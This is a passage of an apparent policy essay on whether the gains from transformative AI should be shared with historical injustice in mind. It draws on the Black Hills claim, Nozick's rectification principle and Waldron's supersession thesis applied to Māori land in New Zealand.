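# Should the distribution of transformative AI's benefits account for historical injustice?

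## What would be shared, and why the past might matter

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it makes some firms and countries enormously richer, governments, companies or international bodies may decide to share part of the gain with others, and they will need a rule for dividing it. Many of the people who might receive a share live in places that other countries conquered, colonised or raided for slaves. Should that history affect the size of their shares, or should only their present needs and prospects count? Philosophers have long argued over the same question about land, slavery and colonial rule.

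### Transformative AI and the windfall

The comparison of transformative AI with the Industrial Revolution goes back to 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, an American grantmaker, described an AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four such definitions and calls all of them "somewhat ambiguous". Economists sometimes prefer a stricter definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses the term for machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, without help. Karnofsky's looser definition is enough here, because a dispute about shares depends on how large the gains are and who ends up holding them.

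Growiec and colleagues expect the benefits of transformative AI to go to few people. Wages spread income widely because almost everyone can work and nobody has more than one brain. But people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their heirs. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everybody has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of public stock. If machines take over most work, income will depend on who owns the machines, and its distribution will become more like that of wealth and stock.

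A windfall is profit from AI so large that it makes up a noticeable share of gross world product, the total value of everything the world produces in a year. The term in this sense comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that AI firms commit in advance to give away part of any such profit under a graduated formula. The paper used 1 per cent of gross world product as an indicative threshold and found no firm in history that had reached it. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had made even 0.1 per cent. Apple made about 0.06 per cent in 2018.

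More recently, Nvidia, the chipmaker that supplies much of the AI industry, made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would come to about $260 billion, or roughly 0.2 per cent of a world output of around $120 trillion. A windfall would still be several times larger.

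There are already proposals to share AI's gains with the public. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax on AI companies to finance a federal fund that would pay dividends (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). By July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was reportedly floating the idea that leading AI companies should give 5 per cent of their equity to American public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). In one survey, 69 per cent of American respondents supported moving half of the big AI companies' stock into a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026). In Britain the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund (*A Piece of the Machine*, 2026).

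These plans would mostly share the gains inside one rich country. Benefit sharing is a broader term for deliberately transferring AI's gains to people who would not receive them through the market. Markets do spread inventions, though an owner can hold them back for a long time. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died whom the forceps might have saved. By contrast, the Swedish carmaker Volvo let every manufacturer use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties in 1959.

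AI companies or states could share computing power and data, access to finished AI systems, or money, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). The paper groups the motives people usually give into growth in poorer countries, those countries' control over their own technology, and the diplomatic interests of the states that lead in AI. Repairing past wrongs is not among them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They name historical injustice as a further argument for this view but leave it undeveloped for lack of space.

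### Three decisions in any scheme

Any sharing scheme has to settle who pays, who receives, and by what measure. Under the Windfall Clause, each firm that signs pays an amount determined by its profit relative to world output. Who receives the money is much less settled. In a shorter paper also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) wanted the money to benefit humanity broadly but left the method of distribution largely to future research.

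The past can matter at any of these points. A scheme might require more from countries that grew rich by conquest, reserve part of the fund for the descendants of people who lost land or liberty, or base payments on what people lost rather than on what they need. These choices are independent. A climate fund, for example, could charge countries according to their past emissions but pay out according to present danger from floods and drought.

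### The bicycle and the hungry neighbour

Suppose a man still has a bicycle he stole, and his neighbour is hungry. He has a reason to return the bicycle because he stole it, even if the owner is rich, has bought a better one and no longer thinks about the old one. This is a backward-looking reason, a reason to give someone something because of what happened in the past. He also has a reason to take his neighbour some dinner, whatever caused the hunger. This reason is forward-looking because it rests on the neighbour's present situation and on what the dinner will do.

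The two kinds of reason also differ in whom they apply to and how long they last. The duty to return the bicycle falls on the thief, is owed to the owner, and ends once he returns it. The reason to feed the neighbour applies to anyone with food to spare, and it returns when the neighbour is hungry again.

Benefit sharing and reparation also differ in what conditions a giver may set. A state that shares its AI systems may require the recipient to follow safety rules, and Dennis and colleagues count this among the attractions of benefit sharing. But a thief returning a stolen bicycle has no right to demand good behaviour first. Some of the dispute over vocabulary comes from this difference. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object that "sharing" may mirror dependency and that "benefits" appears to deny the extractive roots of the profits. If they are right,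 part of what rich countries and companies would offer as generosity is repayment, and the givers have no right to attach conditions to it.

The past gives a reason of its own only if it changes what someone should get when present circumstances are exactly the same. Using history as evidence of present need doesn't meet this test, though it is easy to mistake for a backward-looking reason. For example, an official who wants to find the poorest districts may start with those that lost their land a century ago, because the loss made people poor and their children stayed poor. If she had a good census, she would no longer need the history.

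Rectification means putting right an unjust taking or harm. One form is restitution, which means giving back what was taken, as when a thief returns a stolen bicycle. If he has already sold it for scrap, he can only offer compensation, which means paying for the loss. Someone must then decide how large the loss was, a difficulty that restitution partly avoids. The price of a second-hand bicycle is one answer. But if the owner could no longer get to work, lost her job and fell into debt, the sum depends on a guess about how her life would have gone with the bicycle. That imagined life is the baseline against which her present position is compared. When the injustice happened a century or two ago, estimating the baseline takes far more guesswork.

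Almost all of an AI fund's payments would be compensation for things that nobody can return, though in some cases the money could buy land back for the people who lost it. The exception is a complaint about AI itself, such as one from writers or workers who say that companies took their work to build the systems.

### Four positions and one small fund

Rectification is the view that an unjust taking creates a debt that lasts until someone repairs the wrong, however rich or poor the parties have become. The opposing idea of supersession, from the legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is that changed circumstances can make a holding that began unjustly no longer unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that people should not be worse off than others through bad luck they did not choose. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that shortfalls below that level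 matter most.

These views can lead to very different divisions of the same money. Suppose a fund has $12,000 to give to Ines and Tomas, who are equally poor. A government once seized Ines's grandparents' farm without paying for it, while Tomas's grandparents never had a farm. If only present need counts, each gets $6,000. If past claims come first and Ines's inherited claim to the farm is worth $4,000, she receives that sum and they split the remaining $8,000. She gets $8,000 in total and Tomas gets $4,000.

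Then Ines's cousin turns up. She is heir to the other half of the farm, so her claim is also worth $4,000, and she earns a comfortable salary.

| Rule for dividing $12,000 | Ines (poor, heir to a claim) | Tomas (poor, no claim) | Cousin (comfortable, heir to a claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present need only | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Past claims first, only Ines claims | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| Past claims first, both heirs claim | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

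When both heirs are paid, Ines gets $6,000, the same as she would if the money were shared by need alone. Tomas loses $4,000, all of which goes to someone who is not poor. People who favour historical claims often have the poor descendants of wronged people in mind, and where the poor and the descendants are mostly the same people, the choice of rule may matter little. But a rich heir has the same historical claim as a poor one, and when the fund is fixed, paying the rich heir leaves less for others.

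### Whether a claim exists, and who should meet it

A defender of rectification can reasonably reply on Tomas's behalf that the government seized the farm, so the government should pay for it. If it pays out of its own budget, the heirs receive their $8,000 and the fund still has $12,000 for Ines and Tomas to split. The problem in the last row of the table comes from asking the fund to pay the government's debt.

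Whether past wrongs create claims at all is a separate question from whether AI's gains should be used to meet them. A person can say yes to the first and no to the second. For example, a woman whose bicycle was stolen has a valid claim, but not on a neighbour who has just won the lottery.

A past injustice can justify a claim on the money from AI in particular only if something connects the two. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh discuss connections of this kind, though their subject is the unfairness of today's world economy, including lopsided trade rules and trade in resources that political elites have appropriated. They argue that technology firms benefit from these arrangements and may therefore have a special reason to help correct them. They add that when states fail to act, the responsibility passes to others who have the power to help.

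Both arguments could extend to older wrongs, but they would assign responsibility differently. A firm that profits from a past taking is somewhat like a person who bought the stolen bicycle cheaply, and how much it owes would depend on how much of its profit someone could trace to the taking. The appeal to power applies to any rich firm, whatever its history. It also excuses the original debtor. And if ability to pay determines who pays, it is hard to see why the comfortable cousin's ability to wait should not count against the cousin's claim.

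### Why these cases

All four positions sound reasonable in general terms, and a reader can agree with several of them until they have to be applied to a particular piece of land, a debtor and a sum. Older cases supply these details. The Black Hills of South Dakota are about as strong a case for rectification as there will ever be, because there is a treaty, a date of seizure and a court judgment. Waldron's imagined waterhole in a drought tests the idea that later events can supersede a wrong, and Māori land claims in New Zealand show how that idea works where there are real title deeds. Everyone directly involved in Haiti's payments to France for its independence, or in American slavery, is dead, and although Haiti's payments are documented, there is no agreed figure for the far larger wrong of slavery.

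The report includes Alaska's oil dividend and the international fund for climate damage because both distribute money or try to. Alaska pays its residents equal amounts regardless of ancestry, and the designers of AI wealth funds have copied it, whereas climate negotiators have spent years on who should pay for past harm. The AI proposals come last so that they can be compared with the earlier cases.

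The historical cases are a biased sample because they come from the small class of wrongs that left treaties, ledgers or court files behind. A people whose conquerors kept no records may have just as strong a claim but no way to quantify it.

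## The Black Hills: returning what was taken

The Black Hills are forested mountains in western South Dakota. The United States promised them by treaty to the Sioux, a group of Lakota, Nakota and Dakota tribes who call themselves the Oceti Sakowin, and then took the land in 1877. A century later the Supreme Court ordered the government to pay for it, but the tribes have refused the money.

### How the United States took the Hills

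Justice Harry Blackmun recounted the history of the Black Hills claim in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), which FindLaw reprints. In 1868, after a war in which the Sioux leader Red Cloud fought to keep settlers off treaty land, the United States and the Sioux signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie. It reserved about half of what is now South Dakota for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. They could give up land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed.

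Then prospectors came for gold, and the army was supposed to turn them back. In 1875 a government commission offered $6 million for the Hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. The Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. That November, President Ulysses Grant privately decided that the army should stop trying to turn prospectors back.

Officials next ordered Sioux hunters, who were on land where the treaty let them hunt, to report to the reservation agencies by the end of January 1876. The winter made that impossible, and the army went after them as hostiles. It lost the battle of the Little Bighorn that June but soon forced many of the Sioux to surrender, and took their weapons and horses. The Sioux now depended on government rations, which Congress voted in August to end unless they gave up the Hills. A second commission brought a finished text to the chiefs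 and leading men, and a tenth of the adult men signed it. Congress made it law in February 1877.

The Sioux could not sue until 1920, when Congress gave them access to a court, and they lost there in 1942. They tried again in 1950 before the new Indian Claims Commission, which found for them in 1974. A court then ruled that the 1942 defeat barred them from claiming interest, though it said that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. Congress lifted the bar in 1978. Two years later the Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, an award of $17.1 million, the market value of the land in 1877, plus 5 per cent interest for every year since.

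### Nozick's theory of holdings

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave the best-known theory that supports a debt still being owed after 103 years, when everyone who made the treaty is dead. Nozick held that whether people are entitled to what they have depends entirely on how they got it. A person may justly acquire something that nobody owns, or receive something by a just transfer, such as a gift or sale, from someone who was entitled to it. If everyone got what they have in these ways, the distribution is just, however unequal it is and whatever anyone needs. Nozick concluded that justice gives a state no reason to tax some people to improve the position of others.

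The theory's third principle, rectification, covers holdings that were acquired or transferred unjustly. The transfer of the Black Hills was clearly unjust. The government had agreed to get signatures from three-quarters of the Sioux men but got them from only a tenth, and it had threatened to stop feeding the Sioux.

Nozick's objection to redistribution holds only where past injustices have been put right, as this third principle requires, and there are few such places. The legal scholar Joseph Singer points out that if first possession is the legitimate origin of title, non-Indian Americans cannot trace their titles to a just origin. Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American libertarian, had drawn a similar conclusion about Britain and Ireland, as Byas recounts in *Rectification and Historic Injustice*. Spooner held that those who inherit from conquerors have only a robber's title,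 however much time has passed.

Nozick never worked the principle out in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he neither developed his 1974 theory further nor replied to its many critics. The Black Hills litigation is a better guide to the arithmetic.

### From a taking to a sum of money

To compensate for a wrong, a court has to identify the taking, choose a baseline, estimate the loss, add interest and find the heir.

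A signed treaty should have made the taking easy to identify, but the government argued that it had paid for the Hills in food. It had spent at least $43 million on rations over about 75 years, and the court that ruled in 1942 had accepted that Congress meant this as a fair exchange. Justice William Rehnquist, the lone dissenter in 1980, still found that persuasive and complained that only people's view of the history had changed since 1942. Blackmun's majority opinion answered that nobody in Congress in 1877 had treated the food as a fair price for the land, and that Congress had used it to make hungry people give in. Blackmun also cited a Senate committee's argument, which seems right, that the government had committed two wrongs, first taking the Sioux's livelihood and then their land, and could not count the rations as payment for both.

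The court used the 1877 market price as its baseline, which came to less than $2.50 an acre for well over seven million acres. Market value is what the land would have fetched in a fair sale, but the Sioux had turned down the only sale on offer. They had asked for $70 million, which may have been an opening offer, since sellers often ask for more than they will take. Still, an owner who is free to refuse can hold out for a high price, and a market valuation doesn't account for that freedom.

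The estimate of the loss was narrow too. It covered the land and some rights of way across the reservation. Trespassers had dug out about $450,000 worth of gold before the 1877 Act, but the courts did not count this as a taking by Congress, so the gold's value earned no interest. The award also included nothing for the end of the hunting life. Blackmun thought it reasonable to see the rations as given in exchange for that.

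Simple interest is charged only on the original sum. At 5 per cent, $17.1 million earns $855,000 a year, or about $88 million over 103 years, for a total of about $105 million. Compound interest is also charged on unpaid interest, so the total grows by 5 per cent each year. After 103 years it reaches $2.6 billion, about 152 times the original sum. The table applies both methods to the three possible prices.

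| Price of the Hills, 1877 | No interest | 5% simple, to 1980 | 5% compound, to 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's offer | $6 million | $37 million | $913 million |
| Market value | $17.1 million | $105 million | $2.6 billion |
| Sioux asking price | $70 million | $430 million | $10.7 billion |

Using the highest price instead of the lowest multiplies the debt by about 12, while using compound instead of simple interest multiplies it by about 25. The effect of compounding grows with the age of the wrong. In *Discounting and Restitution* (1997), the economist Tyler Cowen calculates that a theft of $1 billion two centuries ago would be worth $369 billion today at 3 per cent compound interest and $17.3 trillion at 5 per cent.

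The argument for compounding is that the Sioux could have invested each year's interest if the government had paid it on time. But Cowen doubts that heirs can usually claim the full market rate, because the right rate depends on what restitution is for. It might aim to compensate the original victims for their loss, with something added for the delay. Or it might aim to give living people what they would have had without the theft, in which case the full market rate is right only if every generation would have saved everything.

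Suppose the Sioux had received $17.1 million in 1877, earned 5 per cent a year on it, spent three-fifths of the return and reinvested the rest. The money would have grown at 2 per cent a year, to about $131 million by 1980. The actual award equals growth of about 1.8 per cent a year. So simple interest, which looks ungenerous beside the $2.6 billion, produced close to what a fairly thrifty family would have passed on.

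But this calculation leaves out the three-fifths, which would have fed people who went hungry. They suffered that loss even though they are now dead. Cowen suggests that a court could use one aim for the part victims would have consumed and the other for the part they would have bequeathed. He concludes that economics gives no clear answer and that courts must judge directly how much intergenerational restitution is worth morally.

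The heirs are easier to identify here than in most old cases, because the Sioux tribes still exist and can claim as tribes, without anyone tracing family trees. Identifying heirs is much harder when the claims come from individual descendants, as with slavery.

### What the Sioux would have done with the Hills

All these sums treat the taking as a sale at a bad price. If the government had kept its word, the Sioux would have had the Black Hills, not $17.1 million in the bank. Land can feed people every year and still be there for their grandchildren, so how much earlier generations would have spent doesn't matter in the same way.

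Nozick supposed that rectification would rely on the "best estimate of subjunctive information about what would have occurred" without the injustice. But nobody knows what the Sioux would have done with the Hills. They might have kept them untouched, leased them to mining companies or sold them in a bad year, and each possibility gives a different baseline for rectification. Jeremy Waldron adds that owners are free to decide what to do with their property, so a prediction that they would have sold or kept it can't replace their actual decision.

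The philosopher A. John Simmons, who defends historical rights to property, replies that we need not predict everything to be confident that, without force and fraud, Native American tribes would not have parted with the land their survival as peoples depended on. He argues that we know a good deal about how they lived and the choices they made, and can make cautious assumptions about everything else.

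The evidence on the Black Hills mostly supports Simmons. A sale needed the consent of three-quarters of the men, and the Sioux turned down the government's offer. Their leaders did name a price, but they did so while prospectors were trespassing on the land and the army was making only a half-hearted effort to stop them, so the price is weak evidence of what they would have done if the treaty had held. But even if we are sure that the Sioux would have kept the Hills, we don't know how much gold they would have mined or what they would have charged others to mine it. So Simmons's argument supports returning the land much better than it supports any particular payment.

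Heirs can also claim money in a way that avoids the imagined history. The philosopher Stephen Kershnar objects that if victims had been compensated at the time, they or their children would probably have spent the money, so the present heirs have lost nothing. Byas answers that heirs inherit the unpaid claim itself, and nobody can have spent money that was never paid. This answers the objection about spending, but someone must still put a figure on the original debt.

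Simmons thinks historical rights can shrink. If castaways have divided up an island and more people wash ashore, the first group may have to give up some land to make room, but they would keep part of their own land, and nobody could move them to an equally good plot elsewhere. *Rectifying Historical Territorial Injustices* (2024) compares Simmons's theory with one that bases territorial rights on a people's occupation of a place and on self-determination. It finds the second theory more promising for stolen Indigenous land, though it allows that the historical theory can be modified. Under the second theory, what the Sioux of 1877 would have done matters less, because the claim rests largely on the people who live there now and their tie to the place.

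### When nobody knows the history

For wrongs that left no treaty or court file, Nozick suggested that a rough way to rectify the past might be to organise society so that whichever group ends up worst off does as well as possible. This assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that the poorest group is the most likely to contain victims of the worst injustices or their descendants.

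This is odd to find in Nozick's book, because it is close to the principle of John Rawls, whose theory of justice the book attacks. Nozick conceded that the example "may well be implausible", but he thought the important question was which workable rule comes closest to full rectification, given a society's particular history. Until someone has answered that question, nobody can use Nozick's theory to condemn a scheme of welfare payments, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. He even allowed that past wrongs might be great enough to require a larger state for a time.

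In day-to-day operation, this turns a backward-looking theory into a forward-looking rule. Ines and Tomas, who are equally poor, would get the same amount, although only Ines has a claim to a lost farm. But the reason for paying them would still be a debt from the past, and their poverty would be evidence of that debt. The official who looked for the poorest districts by asking which had lost their land reasoned in the opposite direction.

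If new records proved that nobody had ever wronged Tomas's family, a follower of Nozick would have to stop paying Tomas, while someone who cares about need would keep paying him.

The rule may also be a poor approximation even if Nozick's assumptions are true. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 15 of the poorest 20 descend from victims, as do 20 of the other 80. A person in the poorest group is three times as likely as anyone else to have a claim. But if the town pays only that group, it misses 20 of the 35 claimants and pays five people it owes nothing. The rule does better if the worst wrongs left the deepest poverty, as Nozick assumed, but historians would have to establish whether they did.

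Under the rule, some people who reject redistribution in principle could still support a fund that pays the poorest from AI's gains, as a stopgap for debts that nobody can trace. The rule would not help with the Black Hills, where the history is known and the Sioux would have the same claim even if they were rich.

### The money the tribes refuse

The Pine Ridge reservation, home of the Oglala Sioux, covers some of the poorest counties in the United States and had an unemployment rate above 80 per cent, according to PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion* (2011). In 1980 Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala, stopped payment of the award to the tribe. The Interior Department has invested the money on the tribes' behalf, and by 2011 the account had grown from about $105 million to $1.3 billion. Because the returns compounded, the account gained more than ten times as much in those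 three decades as simple interest had added in 103 years.

The present balance is secret. When a CNN reporter asked for it in 2025, the Oglala objected that publishing the figure would weaken the tribes in business negotiations and help people who want to press them to pay it out. The journalist Talli Nauman, who reported the dispute, gives an estimate of more than $1 billion, while another journalist, Amelia Schafer, puts the balance at more than $2 billion.

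The tribes' leaders say they would accept no sum for the Hills, and they have asked Congress for land. Schafer reports that for many of the tribes the Hills are the centre of the universe and the place of their creation stories, so no other land could replace them. Cowen notes that heirs may want the thing itself, such as an ancestral burial ground, and accept no sum in its place. If the thing no longer exists, a court can only raise the payment or give up. The Black Hills still exist, and the government that took them owns much of the land.

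A second reason for refusing would hold even if the Hills were ordinary farmland. The Supreme Court treated the 1877 Act as a use of the government's power to take property so long as it pays. If the Sioux accept the payment, the theft becomes a purchase paid for very late. Frank Star Comes Out, the Oglala president, told Nauman that even the request for the balance was an underhanded way to get the tribe to accept the 1980 award implicitly.

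Not every Sioux agrees with refusing the money. In 2009, 19 members of eight tribes sued to have it distributed, and a court dismissed the suit in 2011 (Red Lodge, 2011, *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*). Their lawyer argued that the government was never going to give the Hills back. This is a serious argument, since poor members go without the money because their leaders refuse it, and some will die before anything changes. The trust account at least keeps the money for their children. The refusal shows that the award has not settled the dispute, and a theory that measures every loss in dollars cannot explain why. It doesn't show that the claim to the land is sound, since people can refuse fair offers.

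In June 2026 all nine tribes in South Dakota voted to develop a bill for the return of federal land in the Hills, according to Perez (2026), in *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*. About 1.2 million acres are at stake, Native News Online reports, or roughly a sixth of what Congress took. NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation* explains that the draft leaves private land alone and does not settle the treaty claims. The proposal is close to Simmons's smaller share of the same land, although the tribes have not given up the rest. It also avoids private owners, against whom the case for return is hardest to make. Burke Hendrix (2011), in *Context, Equality, and Aboriginal Compensation Claims*, observes that Waldron's case for supersession applies only weakly to public land.

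Even this modest plan has opponents among the Sioux. In late 2024 Philimon Two Eagle of the Sicangu Treaty Council said of an earlier draft that Congress would change whatever the tribes sent it, and that only a new treaty could alter the old one. The federal government recognises only the elected tribal governments, while the treaty councils claim descent from the chiefs who signed the old treaty. So people disagree about who may speak for the Sioux nation, even though it is clearly the heir.

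### What an AI fund could pay for

If a fund built from AI profits offered the Sioux the full $2.6 billion, the United States would still owe them something. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, separates compensation, which anyone can pay, from reparation, which has to come from the wrongdoer and may include an admission of wrongdoing. If a third party compensates the victim, the wrongdoer still owes reparation.

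If someone else pays a debt, the debtor arguably owes them the money, much as a burglar may owe the insurer. But an insurer cannot apologise for the burglar or return the stolen goods. Only Congress can hand over federal land, and the price of that land is not what has stopped it. The closest thing to a return so far is a March 2026 agreement under which the Forest Service and the tribes will jointly manage some 13,000 acres, about 1 per cent of the federal land at stake (Bull 2026). According to Schafer, elders had already rejected shared management as too little.

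An AI fund could help people at Pine Ridge because they are poor, as it would help poor people anywhere. The Sioux already take federal money on those terms, and Star Comes Out has complained about cuts to it. The fund would need to state that its payments settle no claims, and ask for no waiver in return. Some critics of benefit sharing object that calling it "sharing" hides a repayment. In the Black Hills, calling it "repayment" would do more harm, because the tribes might then have to send the money back.

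## The waterhole and Māori land: when events overtake a wrong

The Sioux claim to the Black Hills depends on the idea that the land has never stopped being theirs. Jeremy Waldron, a New Zealander, thinks such a claim can lapse even if the taking was wrong and nobody ever put it right. He calls this the supersession thesis and first argued for it in 1992. He restated the argument in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) and admitted to a personal stake in it. His great-grandfather worked as a labourer on South Island sheep farms, on land the Crown had acquired in a purchase that an official tribunal later condemned.

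### The last waterhole

Waldron imagines a wide plain where several groups have each settled at a waterhole. There is enough water for everyone, so each group can fairly tell the others to use their own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole in the east but one. The group that owns it can no longer turn its thirsty neighbours away, and it may have to ration its own water so that there is enough for everyone. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the owners have fewer rights than they had before the drought. Even Nozick allowed that the owner of a desert's last waterhole could not charge whatever he liked.

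Now suppose the neighbours arrive before the drought. They have plenty of water at home, but out of greed they force the owners to share, while letting nobody use their own waterhole. They plainly ought to leave. Then the drought comes, and their waterhole dries up with the rest. Their drinking has become just, even though their arrival was unjust, because they would now be entitled to come and drink if they had stayed at home. It would be odd to make them leave only to let them back in.

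If circumstances affect what a group may fairly keep for itself, they also affect which intrusions are unjust, and so they can affect whether an old intrusion is still unjust today. Anyone who denies this has to say that property rights never change with circumstances, and that the owners of the last waterhole may let innocent neighbours die of thirst.

Waldron thinks the raiders are no longer doing wrong, so there is nothing left to stop. His argument does not depend on how burdensome it would be to move them. Whether they owe the owners something for the years before the drought is a separate question.

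Sometimes the raiders are stuck because of the raid itself. If they had stayed at home, they could have walked to other waterholes further west, but from where they are the trek would kill many of them. Waldron grants that the raiders have only themselves to blame, but points out that their small children would also die on the way. So a wrong can help create the circumstances that later make reversing it unjust. He adds that the owners must share at least until the raiders can practicably move elsewhere, so the duty might one day end.

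### New Zealand since 1840

In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi. In its English text the chiefs gave up sovereignty and granted the Crown the first right to buy their land, in return for protection of their property and way of life. The Crown then acquired most of the South Island, 34 million acres, from the Ngāi Tahu tribe for just over £14,750, or about a tenth of a penny an acre. Ngāi Tahu kept 35,000 acres, about one in a thousand. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the government set up in 1975 to examine such grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably and had repeatedly broken the Treaty.

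Waldron doesn't dispute any of this. But New Zealand now has about twenty times as many people as in 1840, most of them in cities, and many with both Māori and European ancestors. New farming methods have made the hill country productive. The millions of settlers' descendants have nowhere else to live, since Britain has made clear it would not take them. Waldron doesn't find it credible that justice now requires anything like the distribution of 1840. He therefore rejects reversion, the proposal that land and authority should return to the tribes, who would then set the terms on which everybody else could use the country. But he thinks that Māori can properly demand apologies, and that the Crown may owe them at least symbolic compensation.

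In 1992 Waldron wrote only that it would not be surprising if such changes had superseded the injustice. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible in certain limited circumstances, and that it is unclear whether Australia meets them. A waterhole in a drought is also an unusually favourable example for Waldron's argument, because the raiders will die without the water, whereas a family with a large sheep station and a house in town would survive losing the station.

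### Ties that weaken

Waldron's second argument applies even without a drought. People build their lives around what they own, and he thinks this is much of the reason property deserves protection. If a thief keeps a bicycle for twenty years, the owner will have found another way to get to work, while the thief may have come to depend on it. Waldron quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that people grow fond of what they have long enjoyed and manage easily without what they never had. The victim may still long for the stolen thing, and even campaign for years to get it back, but Waldron thinks this is a different kind of tie from the one daily use creates.

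In *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, Loewe argues that the legitimate expectations of current titleholders make the case for supersession stronger than Waldron realised. States have registered and guaranteed their titles, and citizens have planned their lives around those guarantees.

An obvious objection is that the victim's tie weakened only because the thief kept the bicycle. Waldron admits that his conclusion may seem harsh, but replies that we can't pretend a long-lost thing still plays a part in someone's life when it doesn't. His reply is fair if the tie consists of daily use, as with a bicycle or a field that brought in an income. It is much less convincing for the Black Hills, where the Lakota's creation stories are set. Waldron conceded in 1992 that lost land may be as sacred after a hundred years as it was when it was taken.

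Sanderson (2011) takes the point further in *Against Supersession* with the example of the Gitksan and Witsuwit'en of British Columbia, among whom people and land belong to each other and must take care of each other. Such a tie doesn't end just because the government has divided the land into plots and sold them. In a 2022 reply to his critics, Waldron accepted that his account of the link between people and land was thin and that Indigenous understandings should fill it out.

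The argument also weakens some present holders' claims. If attachment protects the settler's great-granddaughter who farms the land, it gives much less protection to a foreign investor who owns shares in a forestry company and has never seen the land.

### How much of the water, and for how long

The philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore accept that events can supersede a wrong, but they separate questions that Waldron's story combines, including how much of the original claim disappears. Suppose the last waterhole gives 1,000 litres a day and each group needs 400 to survive, which leaves 200 that nobody needs. If the drought has cancelled the whole effect of the raid, the groups should take 500 litres each. If it has cancelled only part, the raiders can claim the 400 litres they need, and the owners keep the other 600. Meyer and Waligore call this second case partial supersession.

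The other question is whether the claim is permanently lost. Supersession is dormant if the raiders may stay for now but must leave when a new waterhole appears. It is final if the claim can never come back, perhaps because both groups have lived around the water for generations and it would be wrong to expel either.

Julio Montero, another philosopher, thinks that need entitles the raiders to use the water without making them its owners. They may have to pay for the water, and to move if they can meet their needs elsewhere. *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht 2025) summarises his view as saying that supersession applies only where people lack the minimum that justice requires. Montero says that Argentina, for example, should respect the rights that Indigenous peoples held before colonisation, so long as everyone in the country has that minimum.

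In his 2022 reply, Waldron agreed that supersession comes in degrees and that the waterhole case was at one end of the range. But he denied that the raiders' share must always be smaller, whether because they did wrong or because the others were there first.

A smaller share seems fair for the raiders themselves, but it is harder to justify for their great-grandchildren, who took nothing. The owners' great-grandchildren, however, did nothing to lose the spare water either. Montero and Waldron disagree here mostly about what fairness requires in the present. If justice requires only that everyone has enough, there may be something left over that can be distributed according to history, but equal shares would leave nothing over. Waldron leans towards equality because he thinks people who cannot avoid living side by side should share what is around them as if they were a new community.

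### What the raiders still owe

Even if the raiders are allowed to stay, they still owe compensation for the years before the drought. Harrison argues that changed circumstances can block restitution but rarely block reparation. In New Zealand, returning the land would force people off farms and out of homes, but the government could still apologise, or help tribes buy land within their old holdings when owners choose to sell.

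Waldron's 2022 reply came close to agreeing. He now says that supersession applies to restitution and does not cancel compensation for the wrong. Suppose that, under his model, the raiders owe 100 goats for the original attack and 10 more for each year they stay unjustly, and the drought comes after 20 years. They then owe 300 goats, plus interest for paying late. The drought stops the yearly charge because their presence is no longer unjust, but they still owe the 300 goats, and interest keeps accumulating.

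Meyer and Waligore object that this allows far more claims from the past than Waldron seems to realise, and that it fits badly with his view that justice should look mainly at present people and present needs. Some arithmetic supports them. At compound interest of only 2 per cent a year, a debt of 300 goats grows to about 5,850 after 150 years. The heirs of the raiders would keep their place at the waterhole but owe more animals than the plain could feed. Waldron could choose simple interest, or say that present needs limit how much anyone can collect, but either choice would still cancel much of the old debt.

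Philosophers also disagree about what creates the debt. Harrison thinks reparation requires an injury, meaning that the wrong left someone worse off. Lambrecht thinks being wronged is enough, and uses an example from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man lets himself into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away. He leaves no trace and the owner never finds out. The man has still wronged the owner, and Lambrecht would say he owes some redress. If so, a historical claim can survive even when later events have left the victims no worse off than anybody else. But Lambrecht notes that this settles only whether a claim exists, not how much is owed, which people dividing a fund would also need to know.

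### Seizing first and waiting

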